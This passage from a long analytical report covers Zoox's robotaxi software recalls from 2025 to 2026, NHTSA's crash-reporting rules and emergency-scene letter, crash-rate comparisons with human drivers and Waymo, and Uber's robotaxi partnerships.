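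Zoox found that the problem arose only above 40 mph. At higher speeds, a car has less time to correct a bad prediction and needs more distance to stop. Under hard braking on a dry road, it needs roughly 75 feet to stop from 40 mph and 30 feet from 25 mph, excluding the software's reaction time. That September, Zoox's Las Vegas cars could use only roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, so the fault would have affected only the fastest part of their normal driving.

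Zoox stopped all its driverless vehicles after the crash. On 10 April, after simulations had shown the speed at which the fault appeared, it restarted in areas where the cars stayed below 40 mph but kept them off the faster Las Vegas routes. It confirmed the root cause and wrote an update on 11 April, checked the update by 15 April and installed it across the fleet on 16 and 17 April. The speed restriction made it a reasonable risk to restart before confirming the cause, provided that the simulations were right.

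The repair took nine days, but the recalled software had been in use since 1 August 2024, more than eight months before the crash. It ran on 270 vehicles, including test cars with safety drivers, so the situation must have been fairly rare, or the drivers may have dealt with it before anything happened.

### May 2025: a fallen scooter rider beside the car

On 8 May, three weeks after Zoox resumed full driverless operation, someone on an electric scooter ran into a stopped, unoccupied robotaxi in San Francisco. The rider fell beside the car, which then began to move. It did not touch the rider, whose minor injuries came from the collision. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox admitted that its software could start moving the car without continuing to detect a person lying next to it.

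Driving software tracks a person by connecting what the sensors detect now with what they detected a moment ago. Zoox's software could lose track of someone lying in certain positions close to the car when the car was stopped, about to set off, or moving at less than 0.5 metres a second (roughly one mile an hour). The report doesn't explain why. Sensor placement may have contributed, since only two of the four corner pods cover someone beside the doors. A person flat on the ground would also be harder to detect than one standing up.

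Zoox argued that the risk did not exist at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote teleguidance staff. The scooter crash makes this less reassuring, because the car still moved after an impact had left the rider on the ground. A Zoox should stop when it detects a collision, but it may miss contact with something small or soft. Zoox did not say whether the system missed the scooter or detected the impact without keeping the car in place.

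Regulators had reason to take the case seriously even though the car missed the rider. Shepardson and Sophia noted that driverless companies had faced closer scrutiny since 2023, when a robotaxi from Cruise, then a General Motors company, seriously injured a pedestrian.

Zoox again stopped all its driverless cars, this time for 13 days. It reported the crash to NHTSA the next day and offered the agency a call about it. By 15 May it had found the cause and written an update, which it tested in robotaxis and Toyotas. Staff met NHTSA several times while the update went through safety checks. Zoox installed it on 21 May, put the cars back on the road and filed the recall on 22 May.

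Like the driveway fault, this one had been in the software since at least August 2024. The two faults have little in common, so it is unsurprising that the April update did not remove this one.

### December 2025: crossing lane lines at intersections

The fourth recall began with a wide right turn on 26 August 2025, when a Zoox robotaxi swung partly into the oncoming lane and stopped there briefly. Zoox then searched its driving data for similar cases. By 5 December it had found 62 in which a vehicle had unnecessarily crossed a lane line, partly or fully, at or near an intersection. None had caused a collision, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025).

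The 62 crossings come to about four a week across the fleet. Many may have been slight. Zoox did not say how often the car stopped in front of oncoming traffic, which was dangerous because another driver might not notice it in time. The recall summary reproduced in *Ads software error may cause vehicle to cross center line* (2025) is blunter than Zoox's report, warning that the vehicles may cross the yellow centre line and "drive into or stop in front of oncoming traffic".

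This problem was harder to fix because it had several causes:

- The software sometimes mislabelled double-parked vehicles. A car that mistakes one for a line of waiting traffic, or the reverse, may choose the wrong way past it.
- The route sometimes changed unexpectedly near an intersection, which could leave the car badly placed for its new turn.
- The car sometimes made a poor attempt to avoid blocking cross traffic.

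The explanation in the first item is only likely, because Zoox listed the causes without describing how each led to a crossing. In the last item, the car breaks one rule of good driving while trying to follow another. A human driver stuck in an intersection may also cross a line to get out of the way, but this is dangerous when another car is approaching.

Zoox released a partial fix on 7 November and a further update on 19 December, when it also filed the recall, 115 days after the wide turn. It reported no pause in service this time, although it had stopped all its driverless cars in April and May. No crash had forced a decision, and a pause would have been more disruptive than before because Zoox had opened to the public in Las Vegas and San Francisco that autumn. For much of this period, it was therefore carrying public passengers with software that it knew crossed lane lines.

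Zoox had discussed the frequency and severity of the crossings with NHTSA, which evidently did not insist that the cars stop operating. Continuing may have been defensible if most of the crossings were minor, but the public cannot check whether they were. Zoox's commercial exemption now requires it to report lane departures to NHTSA every month.

### July 2026: smoke at a Las Vegas fire

On 20 June 2026, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene where emergency crews were working. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. One of Zoox's remote staff guided it as it reversed out. Emergency responders then put out traffic cones that closed two of the three through lanes. Nobody was hurt.

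Zoox already had software for recognising emergency scenes. TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* quotes a company statement that the update added the ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke "in certain situations". The older software presumably relied on cues such as emergency vehicles, which the smoke hid. Most people would slow down for heavy smoke without knowing what was behind it, but the Zoox car apparently could not treat the smoke itself as a warning.

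Zoox pointed out that there were no cones around the scene when the car arrived. This partly explains how the car got in, but crews often reach a fire before anyone has had time to close the road. A robotaxi that needs cones to recognise an emergency will be least reliable in the first few minutes, when crews are most likely to need the space for fire engines and hoses.

Zoox told NHTSA about the incident on 25 June, as its demonstration exemption required. Its safety committee decided on 7 July to issue a recall, and the company filed the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) the next day. While the update was not ready, Zoox strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires. It released the update on 15 July and informed NHTSA in a revised report the next day.

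Zoox filed each of its earlier recalls on or after the day it updated the cars. This time it reported a defect that its robotaxis still had, and for a week it relied on keeping them away from fires, which works only if Zoox hears about a fire before one of its cars gets there. It also left the section of the form for the cause blank. The recall covers software in use since 23 April 2026, but because the update added a new ability, earlier versions probably couldn't respond to heavy smoke either.

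The recall became public on 17 July, less than two weeks before NHTSA granted Zoox its commercial exemption.

### NHTSA's letter about emergency scenes

NHTSA had been hearing about similar problems at other companies. On 8 July, the day Zoox filed the smoke recall, NHTSA (2026) sent a letter to developers of driverless systems. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that over several months the agency had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Some had driven into active scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

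Morrison called the inability to deal with emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and said that a vehicle that couldn't interact safely with emergency workers was a danger to the public. He rejected describing these scenes as "edge cases", a term developers often use for unusual situations that their software handles badly but that they consider too rare to indicate much about normal driving. He also reminded developers that human drivers who get in the way can face fines or jail.

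The letter named no company and set no deadline for a fix. NHTSA said it would arrange meetings by the end of the month to hear what developers planned to do, and that it would keep using its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety problems. Zoox had been discussing its own incident with the agency since late June, and knew how NHTSA viewed the matter by the time of its recall. The recall had the same date as the letter, which may have been a coincidence.

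Morrison's argument about edge cases is convincing for a service like Zoox's. Any one car may go months without encountering a fire, but a fleet that drives all day in a busy city will regularly encounter fires, crashes and police stops. A larger fleet will also encounter more of them. If a hundred cars have one such incident in several months, a thousand similar cars would have several in that time, unless the software improves.

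Asked about the fire on 10 August, the day Zoox began charging fares, Zoox chief executive Aicha Evans told Fox Business that autonomous vehicles need regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation*). Morrison told Bloomberg in July that he wanted to finish NHTSA's planned driving standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, several months before the agency's research consortium is due to complete its work. Until then, NHTSA can respond to failures at emergency scenes only case by case.

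### Why the vehicle counts differ

The number of vehicles in Zoox's recalls can be a misleading measure of how its fleet has changed. The count rose from 258 to 270 and then 332, before falling to 105 in July 2026, when Zoox had more robotaxis on the road than ever before.

The first four recalls included both Zoox's converted Toyotas and its purpose-built robotaxis, because both ran the affected software. Zoox had about 50 robotaxis in service in autumn 2025, so most of the 332 vehicles in the December recall must have been Toyotas. TTNews reported that the smoke recall covered only robotaxis.

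Zoox did not explain why it left out the test cars. Their safety drivers can see smoke and take over, but they could also have taken over in the situations behind the earlier recalls. The Toyotas may have run a different version of the software. Of the five figures, only 105 can be used as a count of robotaxis.

A recall covers every vehicle with the affected software, including those that never encountered the problem, so the number of vehicles recalled doesn't measure how often something went wrong. The April 2025 recall covered 270 vehicles after one collision, and the December recall covered 332 after 62 lane crossings.

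### Where the software failed

The five recalls involve faults in different parts of the driving software. The table sorts them by main failure and gives the time from the first incident in Zoox's account to the last update and to the recall report.

| Recall | Vehicles | Main failure | Days to full update | Days to recall report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 258 | Prediction: braked for collisions that were not about to happen | 197 | 323 |
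| April 2025 | 270 | Prediction: too sure that another car would pull out | 9 | 17 |
| May 2025 | 270 | Awareness of people close by: lost track of someone on the ground | 13 | 14 |
| December 2025 | 332 | Route execution: crossed lane lines near intersections | 115 | 115 |
| July 2026 | 105 | Perception: did not recognise heavy smoke | 25 | 18 |

The categories overlap. Mislabelling a double-parked vehicle is a perception error, although it showed up as a badly executed manoeuvre. The braking for a cyclist at a green light could be a prediction error, if the software predicted that the cyclist would ride out, or a planning error, if it left too wide a margin.

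The two prediction recalls show how difficult it is to set the right level of caution. In 2024 the software braked for threats that did not materialise, and people behind the car got hurt. In 2025 it predicted another driver's movements with too much confidence, and the car could not avoid a collision. Braking more readily would reduce the risk from cars at driveways but increase it for motorcyclists behind, so reducing both risks requires better predictions.

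None of the recall reports mentions Zoox's separate collision checker, so its role in these incidents is unclear. It did not prevent the April 2025 collision, though it may have prevented other crashes.

### Incidents since August 2026

By early December 2026, no further Zoox recall, federal defect investigation or serious crash had come to light. This is mildly encouraging because the company had since begun charging fares, added an airport and joined the Uber app. But four months is a short time for a fleet of little more than 100 cars, and nearly seven months passed between the December 2025 and July 2026 recalls.

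A crash leads to a recall only if it reveals a safety defect, and some Zoox crashes have not led to one. Companies have to report certain crashes to NHTSA under a standing order, and Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces one such report from July. A Zoox robotaxi was stopped on a street in Austin when it and a passenger car collided. Nobody was reported hurt, but the robotaxi needed a tow. Platform Aeronaut also reproduces an earlier report, from February, about a Zoox Highlander that collided with an SUV while changing lanes in Santa Monica. That crash caused a minor injury and set off airbags in both vehicles, and both needed a tow. Neither report establishes who was at fault.

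Waymo still has trouble with closed roads and police. On 30 November, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The second problem resembles one Morrison had complained about almost five months earlier. Since Waymo still has such problems with far more cars and experience than Zoox, one update for smoke is unlikely to have ended them at Zoox.

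### Repeated defects or quick repairs

Zoox's five recalls in 16 months could mean that it keeps putting faulty software on public streets or that it reports and fixes faults quickly, and there is evidence for both.

How Zoox discovered these faults reflects poorly on its testing. It runs simulations before each release, yet each of the five recalls began with an event on a public road. In April 2025, Zoox could analyse the driveway fault in simulation within two days of the collision, so its tools could find the problem once staff knew where to look. Cars edging out of driveways, cyclists at crosswalks and double-parked vehicles are also common in city driving. Zoox has a better excuse for missing the case of someone lying against the side of a stopped car, which is much rarer.

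Zoox's record on repairs is better but uneven. After the collision in April 2025 and the scooter crash in May, it stopped its driverless cars at once and updated them all within two weeks. The smoke update took 25 days. All three updates followed single incidents with a fairly clear fault. Zoox took much longer to address the lane crossings, which had several causes, and the braking problem, which it spent months arguing was not a defect. It was also fastest when its cars were off the road and it needed an update to return them all to service.

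In its last four recall reports, Zoox said that it had decided "voluntarily and proactively" to file. That overstates its freedom to choose, because a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. In three of those four cases, Zoox had been discussing the problem with NHTSA before it filed. Even so, it recalled software over lane crossings and smoke when nobody had been hurt and no vehicles had collided. A more defensive company might have argued, as Zoox did in 2024, that such events were too rare or too minor.

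Comparisons with human drivers or ordinary car companies don't help much here. A taxi driver who swings wide at an intersection doesn't cause a federal recall, and other drivers can still make the same mistake. A fault in Zoox's software affects every car until the company corrects it across the fleet. The driveway fault was in the cars for more than eight months before a collision exposed it.

The fixes appear to have worked, since none of the later recalls involves the same fault as an earlier one. However, NHTSA relied on Zoox's own data when it accepted that the braking problem was over, and outsiders can't test the updates. The recalls suggest that Zoox responds fairly well to a clear fault after an incident but is less good at finding faults beforehand. They can't show whether its cars crash more or less often than human drivers do, because crash rates depend on how far the cars have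 driven.

Another serious fault could leave riders without Zoox service for days or weeks. Zoox had not yet opened to the public when it stopped its driverless cars for 13 days in May 2025. If it stopped them now, people using the Zoox app in Las Vegas would have no ride, while Uber could send its customers a Motional robotaxi or a car with a human driver.

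## What Zoox's crash data can show

Zoox's crash rate is the number of crashes its cars have had divided by the number of miles they have driven. Zoox has to report its crashes to NHTSA, which publishes most of each report. No national rule requires Zoox to report its miles, and by August 2026 it had given only a round total of three million for the robotaxis.

### Which crashes Zoox must report

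Since 2021, NHTSA has required the developers and carmakers named in its Standing General Order to report crashes. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. For driverless cars, it covers crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A car can count as involved without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision, or if somebody alleges that it did.

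Zoox has five days to report a crash to NHTSA if someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs a tow, or any vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It must report less serious crashes by the middle of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it must still report if its car struck something or was the only vehicle involved. For example, Zoox doesn't have to report a crash in which a taxi bumps a stopped Zoox and does $500 of damage.

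Before June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact, and two companies sometimes reported the same crash. The new rules eliminated many of these reports, so a fall in reports after that date doesn't by itself mean that the cars were crashing less. For driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, but not for robotaxis, NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of some crashes that end in a tow, a change Consumer Reports criticised.

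A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. NHTSA issued the order in April 2025 for three years, so unless the agency renews it, it will expire about three months before Zoox's exemption does.

Since 2014, California has separately required companies testing driverless cars to report collisions that cause any amount of damage, so its records can include scrapes that are no longer reported to NHTSA. The records include, for example, Zoox's report of a collision involving one of its Toyotas in San Francisco in October 2025 (California DMV, 2025).

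### What a report contains

Each federal report gives the vehicle's make, model and speed, the month and city of the crash, the worst injury, whether police investigated, and a written account. NHTSA withholds the exact day and part of the vehicle's identification number. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the written account confidential, and Torque News complained that Tesla had hidden what happened in all 18 of its crashes. Zoox's accounts are largely readable, apart from blanked-out street names.

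But the company writes the account, and its wording can mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the accounts from every company. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle. The model classified only seven of them that way, because it tended to adopt the company's framing. The accounts also leave out details. In at least 46% of the crashes where the company named a police agency elsewhere in the report, its account did not mention the police.

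### Zoox's reported crashes

The most careful count, in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers July 2021 to the end of 2024. The researchers examined all the companies' reports for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, cases in which a human was driving, and events that weren't really crashes. Of the 53 Zoox crashes left, they judged that ten were, or might have been, serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. The Zoox vehicle struck the other party in only one of those ten.

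Those 53 crashes provide almost no information about the robotaxi. Every crash the study could identify as driverless involved Waymo or Cruise, so nearly all of Zoox's crashes, and perhaps all, must have happened with a safety driver on board.

Later totals come from news sites. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings, three weeks after recalling every robotaxi* (2026) gave 123 collisions in autonomous mode as of March 2026. ClubAlfa, a car site, gave 139 crashes by mid-June, including six since mid-April. Together, these figures would mean ten crashes in a few weeks and then six in two months, so the two sites probably counted different things. Torque News put the number of crashes reported under the new rules at 32. If that figure and the 139 are from about the same date, Zoox filed roughly three-quarters of its reports when companies had to report every contact.

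None of these totals is broken down by city, vehicle or injury, but the individual reports include those details. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports* reproduces the reports it can match to vehicles it tracks. The table gives 11 of Zoox's reports as examples and is not a complete record.

| Date | Place | Vehicle | What happened, by Zoox's account | Injury | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Las Vegas | Robotaxi, empty | Collided with a car it expected to keep turning | None | 30610-10473 |
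| July 2025 | Las Vegas area | Toyota | Pickup, pushed by an SUV, hit the stopped car | Minor | 30610-11515 |
| September 2025 | Miami | Toyota | Electric scooter brushed the stopped car | Minor | 30610-11903 |
| November 2025 | Miami | Toyota | Motorcycle crash after the operator took over | Unknown | 30610-13377 |
| January 2026 | San Francisco | Toyota | SUV swerved into its lane | Minor | 30610-14090 |
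| February 2026 | San Francisco | Toyota | Stopped abruptly and a car hit it from behind | None | 30610-14152 |
| February 2026 | Santa Monica | Toyota | SUV hit its rear corner before a lane change | Minor | 30610-14167 |
| April 2026 | San Francisco | Toyota | Car reversed into it at a red light | None | 30610-15063 |
| May 2026 | San Francisco | Toyota, manual mode | Touched a parked car | None | 30610-15481 |
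| June 2026 | Las Vegas | Toyota | Car hit it from behind as it slowed for a red light | None | 30610-15638 |
| July 2026 | Austin | Robotaxi, occupied | Stopped for a pedestrian and a car hit it from behind | None | 30610-15722 |

Nine of the 11 vehicles were Toyotas. Zoox says someone else ran into its car in seven cases, but its software can still be partly at fault in such crashes. Before the February crash in San Francisco, the Zoox car stopped abruptly just after a left turn, which a following driver may not have expected.

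Some entries need careful reading. A person was driving the Toyota that touched a parked car in May, but Zoox listed the automation as engaged, perhaps because it had been on in the previous 30 seconds. In Austin, the robotaxi's passenger reported feeling dazed, but Zoox recorded no injury.

### Why a count is not a rate

By mid-June 2026, according to ClubAlfa, Waymo had reported 2,009 crashes, Zoox 139 and Tesla's robotaxi service 18. Waymo drives much further than the other two, so these totals don't show that it is the most dangerous. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that it has not adjusted the figures for mileage or fleet size, which companies don't have to submit.

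Crash rates calculated from public mileage can be misleading. Zoox's 139 crashes over three million robotaxi miles come to 46 per million miles, while Waymo's 2,009 crashes over 271 million driverless miles come to about seven. But many of Zoox's crashes, probably most, involved Toyotas, whose miles are not in the three million. Waymo's reports also include some crashes with safety drivers, but its mileage total excludes those drives.

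An independent analyst, dreeves, has tried to estimate miles per incident for Tesla, Waymo and Zoox from June 2025 to January 2026. The estimates depend on assumed minimum and maximum mileages for each company.

### The insurers' criticism

One of IIHS's two main complaints about the federal data is that it lacks mileage. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so researchers can properly calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

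Robotaxi companies also report small crashes much more fully than people do. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of all human drivers' crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Drivers may want to protect their insurance premiums, while a robotaxi company that hides a crash puts its business at risk. Robotaxis also carry expensive sensors in exposed places, so a light knock can easily do more than $1,000 of damage.

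To make a fair comparison, Teoh and colleagues read the written account of every crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company's name on it. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of 736 crashes (22%). For Zoox, the share was 19%. Comparing Zoox's raw crash total with police figures for human drivers would therefore make Zoox look several times worse than it should.

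Tows cause a similar problem. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Companies often collect a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. After the abrupt stop in San Francisco, a truck towed the Zoox Toyota, although nobody was hurt and nobody had called the police.

### What three million miles can establish

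No one is known to have died in a crash involving a Zoox robotaxi. How reassuring that is depends on how many deaths human drivers would have caused over the same distance.

If deaths occur at random at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A fleet with no deaths in *n* miles therefore has a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on its death rate per mile. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one death in those miles would have been more than 95%.

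For Zoox, the upper limit is three divided by three million miles, or one death per million miles. The US rate was 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022 and has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Zoox's upper limit is about 75 times the 2022 rate. Its cars are very unlikely to be that deadly, but their mileage alone can't rule it out. A fleet with the 2022 US death rate would have a 96% chance of driving three million miles without a death.

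If human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, Zoox would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show by this method that its cars are no deadlier. At the 2022 human rate, it would need 224 million. In mid-2026, its roughly 100 cars were averaging about 70 miles a day each, or 2.6 million miles a year for the fleet. At that pace, reaching 250 million miles would take almost a century. With 2,500 cars at the same daily mileage, it would take about four years.

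The national death rate also includes freeways and country roads, where Zoox's cars have driven little or not at all. Teoh and colleagues' figures for human drivers on ordinary streets in four metropolitan areas are a closer match. Those drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against that rate, Zoox would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, still 45 times what it has driven.

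Injury crashes are common enough to be more useful. Human drivers in the same areas had about 1.5 police-reported injury crashes per million miles, so they would have had four or five over Zoox's three million miles. If Zoox's robotaxis had none, the upper limit on their rate would be one per million miles, which is below the human rate. One injury crash would raise that limit to about 1.6, just above the human rate. Zoox has had at least one crash that might count, the May 2025 collision in San Francisco in which a scooter rider had minor injuries, although the police might never have heard of it if a person had been driving.

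Zoox's confidence in its safety predictions, which it expressed to Axios, is therefore plausible for minor collisions, because they happen often enough to test the predictions. For deaths, Zoox still depends almost entirely on its simulations and analysis.

The Next Web reported that Zoox builds its human benchmark from federal crash and mileage data, weighted to match the speeds of the roads its cars use. Zoox accepts that a calculation based on likelihood can miss rare emergencies, so it has separate tests in which the robotaxi must at least match a competent human driver. Both steps are sensible, but neither gives outsiders a result to check.

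### Waymo's record

In an August 2026 comparison of the two companies, Axios reported that Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles. Waymo (2026) had published that total in June, and it covered driving through the end of March. According to Waymo's safety data page, the total had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June, which is about 90 times Zoox's figure.

Waymo has driven far enough to compare its crashes directly with those of human drivers. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over the same distance, while its cars had about three. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are roughly 1,020 and 180. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for injury crashes that people don't report.

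Those are a company's calculations about its own product, so the IIHS study of July 2026 is valuable as the newest independent comparison of crash rates. Teoh and colleagues took Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, kept those that a reasonable person might have reported, and divided their number by Waymo's published mileage. For human drivers, they used police records and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

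Waymo had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The gap varied a lot by city:

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo per million miles | Humans per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
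| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result rests on two crashes, so it shows very little. Waymo's cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers, and had 81% fewer injury crashes. They had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate 50 million miles would have produced only about one, so a fleet no safer than human drivers could easily have had none.

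### Criticism of the study

Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* was sceptical, and noted that Tesla and Zoox were left out of the comparison because their mileage was missing. Electrek stressed that the benchmark was the average driver. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that deciding which crashes people would report is subjective and that their urban areas are larger than the parts Waymo served. For San Francisco, the human figures include Oakland. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' reservations about Waymo's own figures, including that its cars keep to mapped urban roads.

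Empty cars make the injury figures harder to interpret. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang, who studied driverless crashes from all companies, estimated that this explains about 42% of the gap in injuries between automated and human-driven vehicles once a crash has happened. Putting fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but it doesn't protect a passenger in an occupied car.

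None of this comes close to explaining the whole difference. Waymo also does better than human drivers on insurance claims, which don't depend on what people tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a review of 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes, many of which involved bad mistakes by other drivers. There is strong evidence that Waymo crashes less than the average driver on the streets it serves.

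### Why Waymo's results don't transfer to Zoox

Waymo's record shows that a driverless service can be safer than human drivers, but it doesn't show that Zoox's service is. The two companies use different software, sensors and vehicles. Seating and airbags affect how badly a crash hurts people, and half of Zoox's passengers ride backwards. Neither Waymo comparison includes Las Vegas, Zoox's main city. IIHS cautioned that its results might not apply even to cities Waymo enters later.

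The crash records of Cruise and Waymo give no reason to assume that one company's record predicts another's. Both companies ran driverless cars in San Francisco at the same time, but side-on "T-bone" collisions made up 29% of Cruise's more serious driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues judged that the company's own car was, or might have been, the main cause in 22% of the Cruise crashes and 16% of the Waymo crashes. These shares come from only 41 Cruise crashes and 64 Waymo crashes, and the two sets came from different mixes of places and years, so they don't prove that Cruise's software was worse.

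Jang's method doesn't require mileage data, so it could in principle cover every company. But nearly all the driverless crashes Jang compared with human drivers' crashes involved Waymo or Cruise vehicles, and the comparison ended in 2024, before Zoox opened to the public.

### What Zoox could publish

Zoox could fix much of this without new research. Outsiders can already separate its robotaxis from its Toyotas in NHTSA's crash file, because each report gives the make and model, but they lack a proper mileage figure for calculating crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month and place, separating driverless from supervised driving, and that Waymo supports IIHS's call for better reporting.

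The breakdown by city matters because human crash rates differ so much. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A Zoox rate of three would be below the human benchmark in San Francisco but above it in Phoenix. Researchers would also need to work out a human benchmark for the Las Vegas streets that Zoox uses.

Three other disclosures would help:

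- Miles with and without passengers, so that empty cars don't make the injury rate look better than it is for riders.
- A list of the federal report numbers for robotaxi crashes, sorted by outcome. Waymo already offers one for its own crashes.
- The crash, injury and death rates that Zoox predicts for its current software, published before the miles are driven. If it predicted two injury crashes in the next few million miles and had eight, everyone could see that the model was wrong.

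With this information, it might not take long to compare Zoox's injury crash rate with that of human drivers. Suppose Zoox had seven injury crashes in ten million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 15. The upper limit for Zoox's rate would be about 1.3 per million miles, below the human rate of 1.5. At its mid-2026 pace, the fleet would need almost three years to drive the extra seven million miles, but 1,000 cars could do it in about 100 days. Comparing deaths would require a much larger fleet, whatever data Zoox published.

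## Uber's arrangements with Waymo and Motional

By early December 2026, Uber riders in the United States could get driverless cars from at least three companies: Waymo in Austin and Atlanta, and Zoox and Motional in Las Vegas. The arrangements differ in who looks after the cars and whether riders can book them without Uber. Waymo's is the most useful comparison for Zoox because it has run the longest and one part of it has already ended.

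### The Phoenix pilot

Waymo signed a multiyear agreement with Uber in 2023 and put a few of its cars on the Uber app in Phoenix later that year, while continuing to sell rides there through its own app. Uber called the programme "an intentionally limited deployment" with just over a dozen dedicated cars, according to TTNews' *Uber, Waymo end Phoenix robotaxi pilot on Uber app*. The cars carried passengers and, until May 2025, delivered food.

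Waymo put the total at hundreds of thousands of trips, which may include food deliveries. If that means at least 200,000 trips over roughly 900 days, 13 cars would have averaged about 17 trips a day each.

Uber stopped offering Waymo rides in Phoenix in May 2026. Uber said the contract had reached its end date (Quartz, 2026). It promised Phoenix another robotaxi partner but didn't name one. Waymo moved the cars to its work for DoorDash, Uber's rival in food delivery, and for Via, which runs public transport services. People in Phoenix could still book a Waymo through Waymo's own app.

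Waymo's arrangement with Uber in Phoenix is the closest precedent for the Zoox agreement, because both let riders book one company's cars through two apps. Waymo set aside particular cars for Uber, whereas Zoox serves both apps from the same fleet. When the contract ran out, Waymo still had its app, depots and customers, so it lost little by leaving. Zoox would be in much the same position in Las Vegas if it did not renew.

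### Waymo in Austin and Atlanta

In September 2024, Uber and Waymo announced a closer arrangement for two new cities, Austin and Atlanta, where riders would be able to book Waymo's cars only through Uber. The Austin service opened on 4 March 2025 and covered 37 square miles, from Hyde Park through downtown to Montopolis (Uber, 2025). Atlanta followed on 24 June. By then, about 100 Waymo cars were operating in Austin, according to Fortune (2025).

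A year later, Uber said there were hundreds of the cars across the two cities. Reports of the service include fleet sizes but not trip totals, so its usage is hard to judge. At the Phoenix estimate of trips per car, 200 cars would complete about 3,400 trips a day. That would be a busy local service, but less than 0.01% of Uber's daily trips worldwide.

Riders get a Waymo much as Uber customers in Las Vegas get a Zoox. Axios' *Waymo and Uber will bring robotaxis to Austin and Atlanta* (2024) listed UberX, Uber Green, Comfort and Comfort Electric as the ride types that could bring a Waymo.

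In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo supplies the cars and the driving system, while Uber cleans, charges and maintains the cars. Uber said its experience in Phoenix had helped it build up these operations faster. The arrangement let Waymo enter two cities without having to find customers or run every depot itself. But it also made Waymo depend on Uber for the condition of its cars, which later led to conflict.

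### What ends in 2028

In July 2026, Waymo notified Uber that it would launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. Uber confirmed the notice to CNBC and Bloomberg, according to *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026). Only Uber's exclusivity in those cities ends then, though some headlines have treated January as the end of the whole partnership, including Ubergizmo's *Waymo To End Uber Partnership And Launch Standalone App In 2028* (2026).

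Uber said Waymo would open its own service "alongside their existing deployment with Uber", according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. The current Waymo cars will stay on the Uber app until at least May 2028, when the contract expires. Waymo also told the Financial Times that the contract expires in May 2028 and that it allowed Waymo to enter the cities independently in January, according to IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report.

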